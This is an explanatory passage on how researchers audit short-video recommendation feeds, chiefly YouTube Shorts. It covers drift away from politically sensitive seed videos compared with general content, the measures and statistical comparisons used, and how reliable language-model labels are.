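# Auditing short-video feeds for drift: politically sensitive content compared with general content

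## What these audits measure and how they are built

YouTube Shorts, TikTok and Instagram Reels show short vertical videos in an endless stream, with software choosing each next video for each viewer. TikTok counts more than a billion people a month, and *Investigating Algorithmic Bias in YouTube Shorts* (Cakmak, Agarwal and Poudel, 2025) puts Shorts at over two billion. The companies keep the software to themselves, so researchers study it from outside with an algorithm audit. They repeatedly give the system controlled inputs, record what comes back, and infer how the system behaves. *Examining Algorithmic Curation on Social Media* (2025) adopts roughly this definition from Metaxa and colleagues.

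In one kind of audit, researchers open a video on a contested political subject and record the videos the feed serves next. They do the same with ordinary videos about music, pets or sport, and compare how far each feed drifts from its starting point. On YouTube Shorts, feeds that started from political videos have drifted further. This may be because the platform handles politics differently from other subjects, or because the feed returns to what it shows everybody after any unusual video. How well a study can distinguish these explanations depends on its design.

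### How a feed picks the next video

ETCentric's *YouTube Unravels Shorts, Demystifying Discovery Algorithm* contrasts the main YouTube site, where a viewer looks over ten or twenty videos and clicks one, with Shorts, where the same viewer swipes through hundreds of clips. Because a clip that starts by itself isn't a deliberate choice like a click, the system has to learn from what the viewer does next. Kaplan, Patel and colleagues point out in *When ‘For You’ Isn’t for You* that older social networks began with the friends a new user chose, while TikTok begins with implicit signals such as how long the user watches each video.

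According to TikTok, its system first retrieves a large pool of videos that have passed moderation and qualify for recommendation. Models then estimate how likely the viewer is to like, share, comment on, finish or skip each video, or to spend a certain amount of time on it. The system combines these estimates into one score and sorts the videos by it. A similarity check then replaces some top-ranked videos that are too much alike, for example because they use the same sound. Other rules apply along the way, such as one that puts creators from the viewer's region into the feed. Meta's *Instagram Reels Chaining AI system* describes a similar order, in which a light model cuts the candidates to about 100 reels and further models score those. One of Meta's predictions is whether the viewer will watch for less than three seconds. The Center for Human-Compatible AI's *How Platform Recommenders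 Work* (2022) describes this sequence of moderation, retrieval, ranking and partial reshuffling as typical of large platforms.

YouTube publishes less about Shorts in particular. It describes the Shorts feed as personalised and lists watch history, searches, subscriptions, likes and dislikes among the main signals for its recommendations as a whole. It tells video makers that relative watch time, the fraction of a video that people watch, matters more for short videos, and that likes count only "somewhat". Watch time looks like the main signal on all three platforms, though none of them publishes the weights. For suggested videos generally, YouTube also names the video on the screen as the main signal for what to play next. YouTube does not say whether this applies to Shorts, but if it does, an audit's starting video would strongly influence the first recommendation.

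Feeds also include videos on topics the viewer has shown no interest in. TikTok names the exploration of new content as a design goal. *Auditing Algorithmic Personalization in TikTok Comment Sections* (2026) cites an estimate by Vombatkere and colleagues that 30 to 50 per cent of the TikTok feed reinforces known interests, with new material making up the rest. Because of exploration and the similarity check, some movement away from any starting video is part of the design, whatever the video is about. Finding only that a feed moved away from videos about the South China Sea would therefore reveal very little.

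TikTok's description may soon no longer fit its American feed. Forrester's *TikTok Seals The Deal With New US Joint Venture* reports that a mostly American-owned joint venture completed its deal for the US business on 22 January 2026 and now oversees the algorithm there. Backstage's *Cracking the Code* reports that the venture plans to retrain the recommender. An audit that used American accounts before the change measured the older system.

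### One audit, step by step

The largest audit of Shorts on this question, by Cakmak and colleagues, shows how the pieces fit together.

They first collected seed videos, from which recording starts. For politically sensitive content they chose two subjects, the territorial disputes in the South China Sea and Taiwan's presidential election of January 2024, and wrote search phrases for each, partly in workshops with regional experts. For general content they used the names of YouTube's broad categories, such as Gaming and Pets & Animals. A commercial scraping tool ran the searches and returned 2,124 seeds on the South China Sea, 281 on the Taiwan election and 2,137 general ones. The Taiwan set is small because the researchers accepted only videos from 9 to 25 January 2024.

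A script then opened each seed in a fresh browser session with no login, cookies or viewing history, scrolled through the next 50 videos, and closed the browser before starting the next seed. The 50 videos form the recommendation chain, and a video's depth is its position in that chain, with the seed at depth 0 and the first recommendation at depth 1. The script ran three times per seed, watching each video for 3 seconds in one run, 15 seconds in another and up to 60 seconds in the third. If Shorts works at all like Reels, watching each video for 3 seconds is close to skipping them all.

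The researchers collected each video's title, its view, like and comment counts, and a transcript where they could extract one. Because 685,842 videos were too many to watch, they had GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, label each one from its title and transcript. It rated relevance to the seed subject from 0 to 3 and assigned one of three topics (politics, entertainment, or non-entertainment for the rest) and one of five emotions. Finally, the researchers averaged the labels at each depth, separately for each group of seeds, and compared the resulting curves.

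The main YouTube site is harder to audit than a short-video feed. Every video on the main site comes with at least 40 recommendations, each of which leads to 40 more, so researchers cannot follow every path through the resulting tree. Chandio, Dar and Nithyanand (2024), in *How Audit Methods Impact Our Understanding of YouTube’s Recommendation Systems*, followed five paths through each tree, down to the tenth level. A short-video feed serves one video after another, so each session yields a single chain. The researcher must still choose how long the simulated viewer watches each video, and if the feed learns from watch time, that choice affects its later recommendations.

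Researchers call the imitation viewer a sock puppet. Chandio and colleagues trace the approach to *Auditing Algorithms*, a 2014 conference paper by Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues about discrimination on internet platforms. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (2026) credits the same paper with first distinguishing the designs an audit can take. It adds that nearly all later work infers the software's behaviour from its outputs, which reveals effects but little about mechanisms. This limit fully applies to audits of political content. A recorded chain of videos shows that the feed moved on, but the reason has to come from comparing politically sensitive content with general content.

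Researchers have four kinds of evidence on feed drift. Fresh sessions show what the feed recommends after one video to a viewer with no other history. Trained accounts are sock puppets that first search for, watch or like videos on a chosen topic. Pecher, Tuna and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok*, followed 68 of them for ten to sixteen days each. Platform data come from the companies, through research interfaces or randomised experiments on real users. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) rates these experiments as the strongest evidence of cause, though rare and dependent on the platform's consent. In a data donation, users give researchers their own viewing histories, as 347 TikTok users did for a study by Zannettou and colleagues that *AutoLike* (2025) describes.

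### What counts as drift

Drift is the growing difference between what a feed recommends and its starting point. In the Shorts audits, the starting point is a single video, and the difference grows with depth, over minutes. Pecher and colleagues study accounts, and define drift as a gradual change, over days, in the proportion of some kind of video in the user's feed. They distinguish the ratio of videos that match the account's interests to unrelated videos, the ratio of polarising to neutral videos within those interests, and the ratio of one stance to the other within a polarising topic. Only the first is close to what the Shorts researchers measure. The TikTok definition also covers movement in either direction, so an account has drifted if its feed fills up with its chosen topic, whereas the Shorts audits have always used the word for movement away from the starting point.

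Drift is confused with several related ideas, and the usual measures do not catch them all. Partisan skew, for example, is an imbalance between political sides. A feed that follows one party's video with twenty from its opponents may be badly skewed, but it has stayed on politics, so a score for relevance to the subject would hardly change.

Radicalisation is movement from milder to more extreme material. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025) summarises the best-known YouTube audit of it, by Ribeiro and colleagues in 2020, as tracing recommendations "from pseudo-intellectualism to the alt-right". Other researchers have found that YouTube's recommendations drift towards popular and mainstream videos instead, and Chandio and colleagues attribute part of the contradiction to differences in audit method.

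Popularity bias is the tendency to recommend whatever already has many views and likes. It can produce drift even when the algorithm has no rule about politics, since a clip about maritime law will seldom draw as many viewers as a comedy sketch. Cakmak and colleagues recorded views, likes and comments at each depth to look for this bias.

To claim suppression is to claim that drift occurs because the platform gives political videos less reach than their predicted engagement would justify. The design of these feeds does not rule this out. TikTok removes some lawful videos from the recommendation pool before ranking, and YouTube warns creators that not all videos are eligible for recommendation. But a feed with no such rule could produce the same drift if most viewers swipe past political clips and the ranking responds by showing fewer of them.

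### The basic measures

The simplest measure is mean relevance at each depth, where each video is scored on how closely it matches the seed subject. Cakmak and colleagues rescale their 0-to-3 labels to run from 0 to 1. A gradual decline in the mean indicates that recommendations stay related to the subject for a while, and a sharp drop at depth 1 indicates that they move away from it immediately.

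Researchers can measure topic shares by depth without a seed subject. They sort every video into a few categories and report the fraction of videos in each category at each depth. This works for any group of seeds, but it misses shifts within a category. For example, a chain that goes from the South China Sea to a dispute over American tariffs would count as politics throughout.

A third family of measures doesn't use categories. A model turns each image or caption into an embedding, a list of numbers arranged so that similar items lie close together, and the researcher measures distances among the points. Cakmak and Agarwal (2025), in *A Keyframe-Based Approach for Auditing Bias in YouTube Shorts Recommendations*, did this with still frames from the videos and machine-written captions of those frames. Two of their measures, the variance of the points in a group and the typical distance between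 them, describe spread. Spread differs from distance to the seed, since a feed could send every viewer from a naval dispute to the same kind of cat video, and the recommendations would then be close to each other but far from the seed.

The area under the relevance curve summarizes a whole chain in one number. *Simulating User Watch-Time to Investigate Bias in YouTube Shorts Recommendations* (Dagtas, Cakmak and Agarwal, 2025) scored titles from 0 to 2 over 50 depths, so a chain that never left its subject would have an area of about 100. For seeds on the South China Sea dispute, the area was 5.06 when the script watched every video for 3 seconds and 5.75 when it watched videos with matching titles for longer. Both areas correspond to an average score of about 0.1 out of 2 per position.

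The area under the curve measures how much on-topic material a viewer sees, but not the order in which it appears. Three highly relevant videos followed by forty-seven irrelevant ones give an area of about 6, as do six loosely relevant videos scattered along the chain. Measuring how quickly the feed leaves a subject requires the curve itself.

### The difference of differences

None of these numbers means much for political seeds alone, because every feed drifts. The quantity that bears on special treatment is the change from the seed to depth d for sensitive seeds, minus the same change for general seeds. Write S(d) for the average of some measure at depth d in the sensitive group and G(d) for the average in the general group. Then

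D(d) = [S(d) − S(0)] − [G(d) − G(0)]

Relevance falls as a feed drifts, so a negative D on that measure means that the sensitive chains lost more relevance. Distance and spread rise with drift, so on those measures the same finding gives a positive D. The subtraction removes any effect that is equal in both groups, such as that of a similarity check, a site-wide trend on the day of the audit, or the location of the researchers' computers.

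Cakmak and Agarwal publish enough figures for a worked example. They followed 500 seeds per group to depth 10 and pooled all ten recommendations, so the result covers the whole chain, not a single depth. The table uses their variance scores for the still frames.

| Seed group | Spread of seeds | Spread of recommended videos | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| South China Sea | 4.23 | 89.13 | 84.90 |
| General content | 12.86 | 59.69 | 46.83 |
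| Difference of the two changes | | | 38.07 |

The positive result is consistent with the paper's conclusion that the sensitive chains scatter more widely, but it also depends on where each group began. The South China Sea seeds, all found with phrases about a single dispute, were much closer together than the seeds from fifteen broad categories, and that difference accounts for 8.63 of the 38.07. The remaining 29.44 is the difference between the two sets of recommended videos. The total for captions is nearly the same, at 35.75, of which 3.53 comes from the seeds.

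Economists use the same subtraction to estimate a policy's effect on one region by comparing it with another. Both uses assume that the two groups would have changed by equal amounts without the special treatment. This is a strong assumption for a video feed. Political videos may be rare in the feed everyone gets while entertainment is common, so political seeds could drift further from their topic even if the platform treats every seed alike. Identical runs of an audit also return different videos, so a small D may be noise.

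Relevance is hard to measure for G(d) because it has to be scored against a subject. Cakmak and colleagues left the general seeds out of their relevance analysis because the group was too mixed to have a clear theme. Their relevance curves therefore show how fast the feed moves away from Taiwan or the South China Sea, with no matching curve for general content. Their topic shares cover all three groups, so they do allow the subtraction. A researcher could get relevance scores for both political and general content by comparing each recommended video with its own seed, so that a chain starting from a football clip would score lower once it moved away from football.

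## YouTube Shorts chains labelled from titles and transcripts

The 685,842 videos in the audit by Cakmak and colleagues consist of 4,542 seeds and 681,300 recommendations. The seeds form three groups, and each seed started three chains of 50 recommendations (4,542 × 50 × 3 = 681,300).

This total counts positions in chains, so a dance clip that appeared in 300 chains would count 300 times. It also overstates the sample size, because the 50 videos in a session all come from one feed responding to one simulated viewer. For most purposes the sample size is the number of seeds, which is 4,542 overall and 281 for Taiwan.

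Playing the videos took most of the time. The three chains from one seed last up to 65 minutes, and the whole audit up to 205 days. *Efficient Data Retrieval and Comparative Bias Analysis of Recommendation Algorithms* (Dagtas, Cakmak and Agarwal, 2025) explains that the same research group gets through this much footage by running many browsers in parallel. In a speed test with 100 seeds, 40 browsers took 23 minutes, compared with nine hours for a single browser.

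### Relevance to the seed

GPT-4o rated how closely each video matched the seed's subject. The political seeds scored high or medium, as expected, since the researchers had found them by searching for that subject. At depth 1 the average score fell to nearly zero, whether the script played each video for 3, 15 or up to 60 seconds. Titles scored higher than transcripts at depth 0 because the transcripts contained more filler and off-topic talk.

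The Shorts chains lost nearly all their relevance in one swipe, which suggests that the seed had very little influence on what came next. *Multimodal Analysis of Content Drift and Algorithmic Bias in YouTube Recommendations* (Cakmak, 2026), a doctoral dissertation that brings the group's studies together, describes a cumulative drift away from the seed's subject, but such an early drop leaves little to accumulate. YouTube says the video on screen is the main signal for its suggestions in general. The Shorts result is some evidence that the same is not true when a viewer with no history opens a Short from a link.

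Cakmak and colleagues never scored relevance for the general chains, so their audit doesn't establish whether the drop in relevance is specific to political content. If a chain that starts from a goldfish video also leaves the topic of fish at depth 1, then the difference of differences for relevance, D(1), is about zero, and the drop is a feature of Shorts unrelated to the South China Sea. If the goldfish chain stays with aquariums for ten videos, something about political seeds does need explaining.

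### Topic, tone and popularity

The other measures do cover all three groups.

| Measure | South China Sea chains | Taiwan election chains | General chains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance to the subject | High or medium at depth 0, near zero at depth 1 | High or medium at depth 0, near zero at depth 1 | Not scored |
| Topic | Mostly politics at depth 0, mostly entertainment from depth 1 | Mostly politics at depth 0, then a mixture in which entertainment soon has the majority | Mostly entertainment throughout; politics falls from about 10 per cent to nearly zero |
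| Emotion | Neutral and angry at depth 0, then more joyful | Mostly neutral at depth 0, then more joyful | Joyful and neutral throughout |
| Views, likes and comments | Sharp rise after the seed | Sharp rise after the seed | Sharp rise after the seed |

Politics made up about a tenth of the general seeds, which is unsurprising because two of the fifteen search terms were News & Politics and Nonprofits & Activism. It then almost disappeared along the chains, which Cakmak and colleagues take as a sign that Shorts systematically avoids politics in general recommendations. The same thing would happen if all the chains ended up at the average feed, meaning what YouTube shows a viewer it has no data on, and politics were rare there. The general chains otherwise look stable largely because they were already mostly entertainment at depth 0 and had little room to change.

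The result for tone adds less than it seems to, because tone depends partly on topic. GPT-4o rated the emotion expressed in a title or transcript, and comedy videos are more cheerful than videos about a standoff between coast guards. When a chain moves from politics to entertainment, anger will usually fall and joy rise, even if the feed doesn't favour happy videos as such. To find such a preference, a researcher would have to hold the topic fixed and check, for example, whether the few political recommendations were more cheerful than the political seeds.

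Popularity is the only measure that also changed in the general chains. Cakmak and colleagues plotted views, likes and comments on a logarithmic scale, where each step is a tenfold increase. All three counts jumped after the seed in every group and at every watch time, then roughly levelled off. A popularity bias that applies equally to all subjects would produce this pattern. Part of the jump is an artefact, because a keyword search returns many obscure clips, so almost any feed would look popular by comparison, and YouTube's recommendations themselves add to a video's views.

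If the feed simply favours popular videos, it is unclear why so few of the popular ones are political. Narkar, Vohra and KhudaBukhsh (2025), in *Audience Engagement with Political Messaging on YouTube Shorts*, collected 38,838 videos from 100 political channels and found that the Shorts drew more views and likes than the long videos, but fewer comments. Political videos can therefore find an audience in this format, but the sample has no comedy or music channels, which political Shorts compete with for a place in the feed.

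Cakmak offers a commercial explanation in Tubefilter's *Research shows that YouTube Shorts steers from viewers away from political content*, saying that YouTube wants to "remove you from that area or topic" and push a happier one because that raises engagement and earns more money. The audit did not measure revenue and cannot show what YouTube intends, but the rise in popularity across all three groups fits an engagement explanation better than a rule aimed at politics. A later audit of 84,816 Shorts by the same researchers, summarised in COSMOS Research Center's *The Role of YouTube Algorithms and Creator Patterns in Shaping Human Behavior*, also fits the engagement explanation better, as the feeds converged on videos of moderate physical activity whatever the simulated viewer had watched at first.

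At the longest watch time, up to 60 seconds per video, topics, emotions and view counts began to swing up and down after about the tenth recommendation. Cakmak and colleagues noticed that the swings often coincided with advertisements. In their own 60-second chains, Dagtas and colleagues traced the dips in engagement to an advertisement at every fifth position, and confirmed by hand that a viewer who watches everything to the end commonly gets one that often. If a fifth of the later positions in a chain are advertisements, they will look like drift away from whatever subject the chain started on. Advertisements should appear in chains from political and general seeds alike, so the subtraction in D(d) would remove most of their effect, but the curve for political seeds alone includes all of it.

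### How far to trust the labels

Except for popularity, every result so far depends on GPT-4o, and its instructions were short. For topic, the researchers told the model that it "classifies a given sentence according to topic categories" and listed the three labels without defining any of them. The model had to pick one label even when a video was arguably both politics and entertainment, such as a late-night host mocking a senator.

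The researchers chose GPT-4o after testing three models on datasets that people had already labelled. It averaged 85 per cent correct on topic (BBC articles and HuffPost headlines), 79 per cent on relevance (web-search passages and question-and-answer pairs) and only 67 per cent on emotion (Reddit comments and written dialogues). Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 35 per cent on topic, which is about what guessing among three labels would achieve. A capable model should not do that badly on news, so there may have been a fault in the instructions or in how the researchers read its answers.

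None of these datasets contains short videos. Cakmak and colleagues acknowledge this and call the benchmarks a practical proxy, since no labelled collection of Shorts existed. The benchmarks are easier to label than Shorts, because a BBC article is edited prose with a clear subject, while a Short may consist of a five-word title, an emoji and a song.

#### What label errors do to a small share

An overall accuracy of 85 per cent isn't enough to work out how labelling errors change a topic's share of the feed. That takes two numbers: r, the fraction of political videos that the model catches, and f, the fraction of other videos that it wrongly calls political. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, face the same problem when they estimate how much of what people see on Pinterest breaks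 the site's rules. If θ is the true share, then

observed share = r × θ + f × (1 − θ)

If 2 per cent of the videos in a feed are political, a model that catches 85 per cent of them and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the rest will label 6.6 per cent of the feed as political. The correctly labelled videos make up 0.85 × 2 = 1.7 per cent of the feed, and the false alarms make up 0.05 × 98 = 4.9 per cent. The labelled share is more than three times the true share, and about three in four of the labelled videos aren't political.

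For a rare topic, false alarms therefore matter much more than misses, and Dobi and colleagues write their model's instructions mainly to prevent them. A researcher who knows r and f can also undo the damage, with a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

true share = (observed share − f) / (r − f)

In the example, this gives (6.6 − 5) / 0.80 = 2 per cent. Dobi and colleagues apply the correction once f reaches about a tenth of the observed share, and here f is three quarters of that share.

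Errors like these cannot have produced the collapse in the political chains, because uniform labelling errors make drift look smaller than it is. If 90 per cent of the seeds and 2 per cent of the recommendations were political, the same model would label 77 per cent and 6.6 per cent as political, a fall of about 70 points where the true fall is 88. Any difference between two shares shrinks by the factor r − f, here 0.80, and so does D(d) as long as the error rates are the same in both groups.

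Labelling errors distort differences between small shares much more. Suppose that at some depth the chains from political seeds contain 4 per cent politics and the average feed contains 2 per cent, so the political seeds have doubled the amount of politics a viewer sees. With the model in the example, the measured shares would be 8.2 and 6.6 per cent, a modest difference that could easily be mistaken for noise. Labels of this quality can therefore hide whether a political seed affects the feed at all, which is close to the central question about special treatment.

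GPT-4o's false-alarm rate, f, was probably lower than the 5 per cent in the example. At 5 per cent, the observed share of politics could not fall below about 5 per cent, yet Cakmak and colleagues describe the political share of the general chains as nearly zero. The rate could still be 2 or 3 per cent, because a curve at that height also looks like nearly zero on a chart that runs from 0 to 1. Even a 2 per cent rate would turn a true share of 2 per cent into an observed 3.7 per cent.

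The error rates may also differ between seeds and recommendations. The researchers found the seeds by searching for phrases such as "Scarborough Shoal standoff", so many of the titles probably reveal the subject. A political video later in a chain may have a title like "wait for the end". Ignoring false alarms, if the model detects 95 per cent of political seeds but only half of political recommendations, a true fall in the political share from 90 to 10 per cent would be measured as a fall from about 86 to 5 per cent. The size of the drop hardly changes, but the remaining political share appears to be half its true value.

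#### Checking labels on the videos themselves

Checking the labels against a hand-labelled sample of the recommended videos gives much better evidence of their accuracy than a score on BBC articles. For *TikTok's recommendations skewed towards Republican content during the 2024 U.S. presidential race* (2025), three political science students labelled 500 randomly chosen transcripts from the audit itself. On the first question, the language models' majority answer matched the students' majority answer 96.5 per cent of the time.

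Random samples contain few relevant videos when the topic is rare. In the watch-time simulation, Dagtas and colleagues checked 100 of GPT-4o's relevance labels by hand and found over 85 per cent agreement. If 2 per cent of the recommendations were on topic, a random 100 would contain about two such videos, far too few to estimate r. To avoid this problem, Dobi and colleagues sample more heavily from items that another model has flagged as risky, then weight the results to compensate. At Pinterest this raised the proportion of useful cases by a factor of 6 to 11. An auditor of Shorts could do the same with any rough keyword filter for politics.

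There is now much less reason to doubt language models' labels for text. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, compared how 13 language models and three trained human coders labelled the same texts from 14 political science studies. Recent models agreed with the humans about as often as the humans agreed with each other, and only an older, weaker model agreed less often. The disagreements were mostly on texts that also divided the humans, and clearer instructions reduced them. GPT-4o was not among the 13, but the finding suggests that an audit today should focus on defining "politics" clearly. The study's coding instructions defined each category and gave rules for applying it, which the Shorts prompts did not.

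A better model still can't make up for information missing from the title and transcript. Dagtas and colleagues tried to collect transcripts for *Efficient Data Retrieval* but dropped them after finding that most of their Shorts had music and no speech. Cakmak and colleagues kept transcripts. For a clip with only music, the transcript is either empty or song lyrics, so GPT-4o has to judge topic and emotion from the title or the lyrics.

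In *What Does the Model See?*, Pipal, Vogel and Wack (2026) gave six language models the same German TikTok news videos in several forms to measure how much the input matters. They compared the models' labels with those of human coders using macro-F1, a score from 0 to 1 that weights rare and common categories equally. On a subsample of 150 videos, one model scored 0.67 on a set of news questions when given only the caption, hashtags and other metadata, which is roughly what a title-only audit supplies. It scored 0.80 when also given the speech and on-screen text. Two other models improved by about 0.1.

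Pipal and colleagues found that no form of input was best for every model and question. Even with the most accurate input in each case, 45 per cent of the estimated shares were more than ten percentage points from the human figure. Their samples deliberately included many examples of rare categories, so the errors in a real feed would differ in size. But a ten-point error is five times the whole share of a topic that takes up 2 per cent of the feed.

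Cost is no longer much of a reason to leave out the images. Pipal and colleagues put the computing cost of labelling 1,000 news videos from still frames and sound at $0.34 to $1.13. At those prices, labelling all 685,842 positions in the Shorts audit would cost less than $800, not counting the work of downloading the videos.

### When watch time matters

In a July 2025 paper, Cakmak and colleagues concluded that watch time has no meaningful effect on relevance. Two of the three researchers published an apparently opposite result the same month, with Dagtas as lead author. That study collected 1,000 seed videos for each of four geopolitical themes. Two themes were broad (Russia's influence in the world and China's global expansion) and two were specific conflicts (the Russia–Ukraine war and the South China Sea dispute). Each seed started two chains of 50 recommendations, for a total of 404,000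 videos including the seeds.

In one chain, the script played every video for 3 seconds. In the other, GPT-4o rated each title's relevance from 0 to 2 as the chain ran, and the script played the video for 3, 15 or 60 seconds depending on the rating. The table gives the area under the relevance curve for each theme and the average score per recommendation, which is the area divided by 50.

| Theme | Area, 3 seconds for all | Average score | Area, interest-based | Average score | Change in area |
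|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia, broad | 8.10 | 0.16 | 15.92 | 0.32 | +97% |
| Russia–Ukraine war | 6.82 | 0.14 | 8.45 | 0.17 | +24% |
| China, broad | 5.14 | 0.10 | 12.88 | 0.26 | +151% |
| South China Sea | 5.06 | 0.10 | 5.75 | 0.12 | +14% |

Even the highest average, 0.32 out of 2, is equivalent to eight highly relevant videos or sixteen loosely relevant ones in a chain of fifty, so most of what the simulated viewer saw was about something else. The 3-second average for the South China Sea is 0.10, or 0.05 on the 0-to-1 scale of the 685,842-video audit, which matches the near-zero relevance found in that audit.

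The conclusions about watch time are compatible because the viewers behaved differently. In the 685,842-video audit, the script gave every video in a chain the same watch time, so it showed no preference between, for example, a coast-guard clash and a prank at the 60-second setting. The interest-based viewer watched the clash for a minute and swiped past the prank after 3 seconds. Shorts seems to respond to such differences in watch time between videos. Cakmak's dissertation calls Shorts a "behavior-sensitive environment", which agrees better with the simulation than with the earlier claim that watch time doesn't matter.

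Watching every Short for the same number of seconds may not be neutral. YouTube tells creators that the fraction watched matters more for short videos, and 15 seconds covers all of a 12-second joke but only a quarter of a one-minute explainer. If political Shorts run longer than comic ones, a script that watches each for 15 seconds signals a preference for comedy.

The collapse in relevance at depth 1 is also probably poor evidence that YouTube ignores how long people watch. Dagtas and colleagues mention that YouTube loaded recommendations beneath a Short as soon as their script opened it, so the feed had probably picked the first recommendation before the script had watched anything. If so, no watch-time setting could have prevented the collapse.

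#### Why the narrow themes gained so little

Dagtas and colleagues take the small gain for the South China Sea as a sign that the algorithm responds less to interest in detailed or complex topics, but two facts about the study's design suggest a simpler explanation.

Over a whole 3-second chain, the South China Sea seeds led to the equivalent of about five loosely relevant videos, so the interest-based viewer had few chances to show interest. This can be only part of the explanation, because the broad China theme started from almost the same level, 5.14, and more than doubled.

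Videos can also count as relevant to the broad China theme more easily than to the South China Sea theme. A simulated viewer who lingers on a clip about the Scarborough Shoal may well get more videos about China's navy, economy or leaders. Many of these would raise the score under the broad China theme, but most would score zero under the South China Sea theme. The feed could therefore respond equally strongly to viewers of both themes and still produce the figures in the table. Rescoring the South China Sea chains against the broad China theme would show whether this happened, without new recordings.

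GPT-4o's title scores both set the watch time and measured the outcome. If the model wrongly counts street-food videos from Shanghai as relevant to China's global expansion, the script watches them for longer, the feed serves more of them, and the area under the curve rises. The feed did respond to what the viewer watched, but the rise is doubtful evidence that it supplied more geopolitics. A second model or human coders could score the outcome independently.

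The reported test results also imply fewer pairs of chains than the 1,000 per theme that the design provides. In a paired t-test, the t statistic and p-value together determine the number of pairs. The values for the broad Russia theme (t = 18.4, p = 2.4 × 10⁻⁴⁶) correspond to about 220 pairs, and those for broad China (t = 14.4, p = 8.8 × 10⁻³⁰) to about 147. Perhaps the tests used only a subset of the chains. The large gains would be convincing with either number of pairs, but the South China Sea gain (p = 0.028) would not be significant after a strict correction for testing four themes, which requires a p-value below 0.0125.

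Dagtas and colleagues also acknowledge that they did not control for trending videos, time of day or regional popularity. Their simulation shows that selective watching keeps more of a broad political theme in the feed. But all four of their themes are political, so the simulation cannot show whether a football or cookery fan would have kept more of their topic.

### Shorts compared with long videos

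Dagtas and colleagues also compared Shorts with ordinary YouTube videos, using seed videos about the South China Sea for both. For long videos, they followed the top five recommendations from each video for up to about five levels. For Shorts, they followed single chains to a depth of 50. They connected from the United States without logging in for both formats.

Recommendations for both long videos and Shorts moved towards videos with more views, likes and comments. On long videos the increase was gradual, while on Shorts most of it came right after the seed. Joy rose in both formats, but by almost five times as much on Shorts. Anger fell in both, and on Shorts it went from about 0.3 to just under 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. Neutral tone rose along the long-video recommendations and fell along the Shorts chains. Average toxicity, which a separate model rated, stayed close to zero.

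They conclude that the Shorts algorithm is "much more dangerous and biased" than the one for long videos. The measurements don't support such a strong claim. Depth means something different in the branching tree of suggestions for long videos than in the single chain for Shorts. The emotion scores for Shorts use only titles and descriptions, and neither format has a comparison group of general seeds.

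If YouTube had a general rule against recommending videos about the South China Sea, one would expect political chains to change abruptly on long videos as well as on Shorts. The slower change on long videos fits a simpler explanation, that the current video strongly influences suggestions for long videos but only weakly influences the Shorts feed. A rule that applied only to Shorts would also fit, and testing for one would require general seeds in both formats.

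## The same comparison made from video images

Many Shorts have a vague title and no speech, so an audit that uses only text can miss what the viewer sees. Hashtags are no more reliable than titles. Masood, Kannan and colleagues (2025), in *Counting How the Seconds Count*, found two TikTok videos tagged #reddye, one about dyeing hair and the other about food colouring.

In their September 2025 audit of YouTube Shorts, Cakmak and Agarwal used video images to compare the two kinds of content, and concluded that recommendations shift further from politically sensitive seeds than from general ones. Their measures cover both groups of seeds, unlike the relevance scores in the text-labelled audit. But they measured how widely the videos scatter on a computer-drawn map, which is a poor stand-in for drift.

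### From videos to points on a map

With 500 seeds in each group and ten recommendations per seed, the audit covered 11,000 videos. The researchers reduced each video to a few still images, or keyframes. *PRISM* (Cakmak, Agarwal and Poudel, 2025) describes the software for this step. The software averages the colour of each frame and measures how much that average changes from one frame to the next, on a scale that matches human vision. It ignores changes too small to see, and keeps a frame if the change exceeds the video's mean change by more than one standard deviation. It would keep a frame when a video cuts from a dark cabin to a bright sea, but probably not when a new border appears on a map, because the average colour hardly changes.

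PRISM's accuracy score is the share of its chosen frames that fall close to a reference keyframe, so missing important frames doesn't lower it. PRISM scored 99.5 per cent on BBC nature documentaries but 66 per cent on a set of short, fast-cut videos, which are more like Shorts.

In the audit, PRISM selected 29,953 keyframes, fewer than three per video, from 664,430 frames. That is about 60 frames per video, or only two seconds of footage at 30 frames a second, so Cakmak and Agarwal probably sampled frames sparsely first, a step they don't describe. If the sampled frames were half a second or more apart, a moving camera could produce as big a jump in colour as a cut.

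A vision model from Meta, Llama-3.2-11B-Vision-Instruct, then wrote a caption for each keyframe. It answers about 73 per cent of questions correctly on a benchmark about text in images. Misreading text matters here because on-screen text, such as a headline or the name on a ship's hull, may be the only sign that a clip is political. The researchers do not report checking the captions against the Shorts.

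Next, they turned the keyframes and captions into embeddings, or vectors, with a model called CLIP. CLIP has one network for images and another for text, and it was trained to give a picture and its caption similar vectors. The researchers scaled every vector to length one, so that the vectors differ only in direction.

CLIP's vectors have far too many dimensions to plot, so the last step was to reduce them to two with a program called UMAP. It finds each vector's nearest neighbours and arranges the points on a map so that neighbours stay close together. On the maps for the South China Sea, the seeds form a tight cluster and many recommendations fall outside it. On the maps for general content, the seeds are already scattered and the recommendations overlap with them.

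### How much the spread grew

Cakmak and Agarwal back up the maps with their two measures of spread. The table gives both, with the ratio of recommendations to seeds.

| Measure | South China Sea: seeds | Recommendations | Ratio | General: seeds | Recommendations | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance, captions | 4.29 | 79.13 | 18.4 | 7.82 | 46.91 | 6.0 |
| Variance, frames | 4.23 | 89.13 | 21.1 | 12.86 | 59.69 | 4.6 |
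| Distance, captions | 3.50 | 15.63 | 4.5 | 4.70 | 11.55 | 2.5 |
| Distance, frames | 3.48 | 16.74 | 4.8 | 6.11 | 13.32 | 2.2 |

Caption variance grew 18-fold in the South China Sea group and 6-fold in the general group. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because much of the difference comes from the seeds, and YouTube's recommendations did not affect how alike the seeds were. The South China Sea recommendations varied about 1.7 times as much as the general ones, and the general seeds varied about 1.8 times as much as the South China Sea seeds, which together give the threefold difference in growth. For frames, the same ratios are 1.5 and 3.0, so the difference in growth is 4.5-fold and most of it comes from the seeds.

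Variance also exaggerates the contrast because it squares distances. The typical distance between the captions of two recommended videos was 35 per cent greater in the South China Sea group than in the general group, and the typical distance between their frames was 26 per cent greater. Even these smaller gaps need explaining, because two sets of chains that had both ended in the average feed should be about equally spread.

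### Why the figures must come from the map

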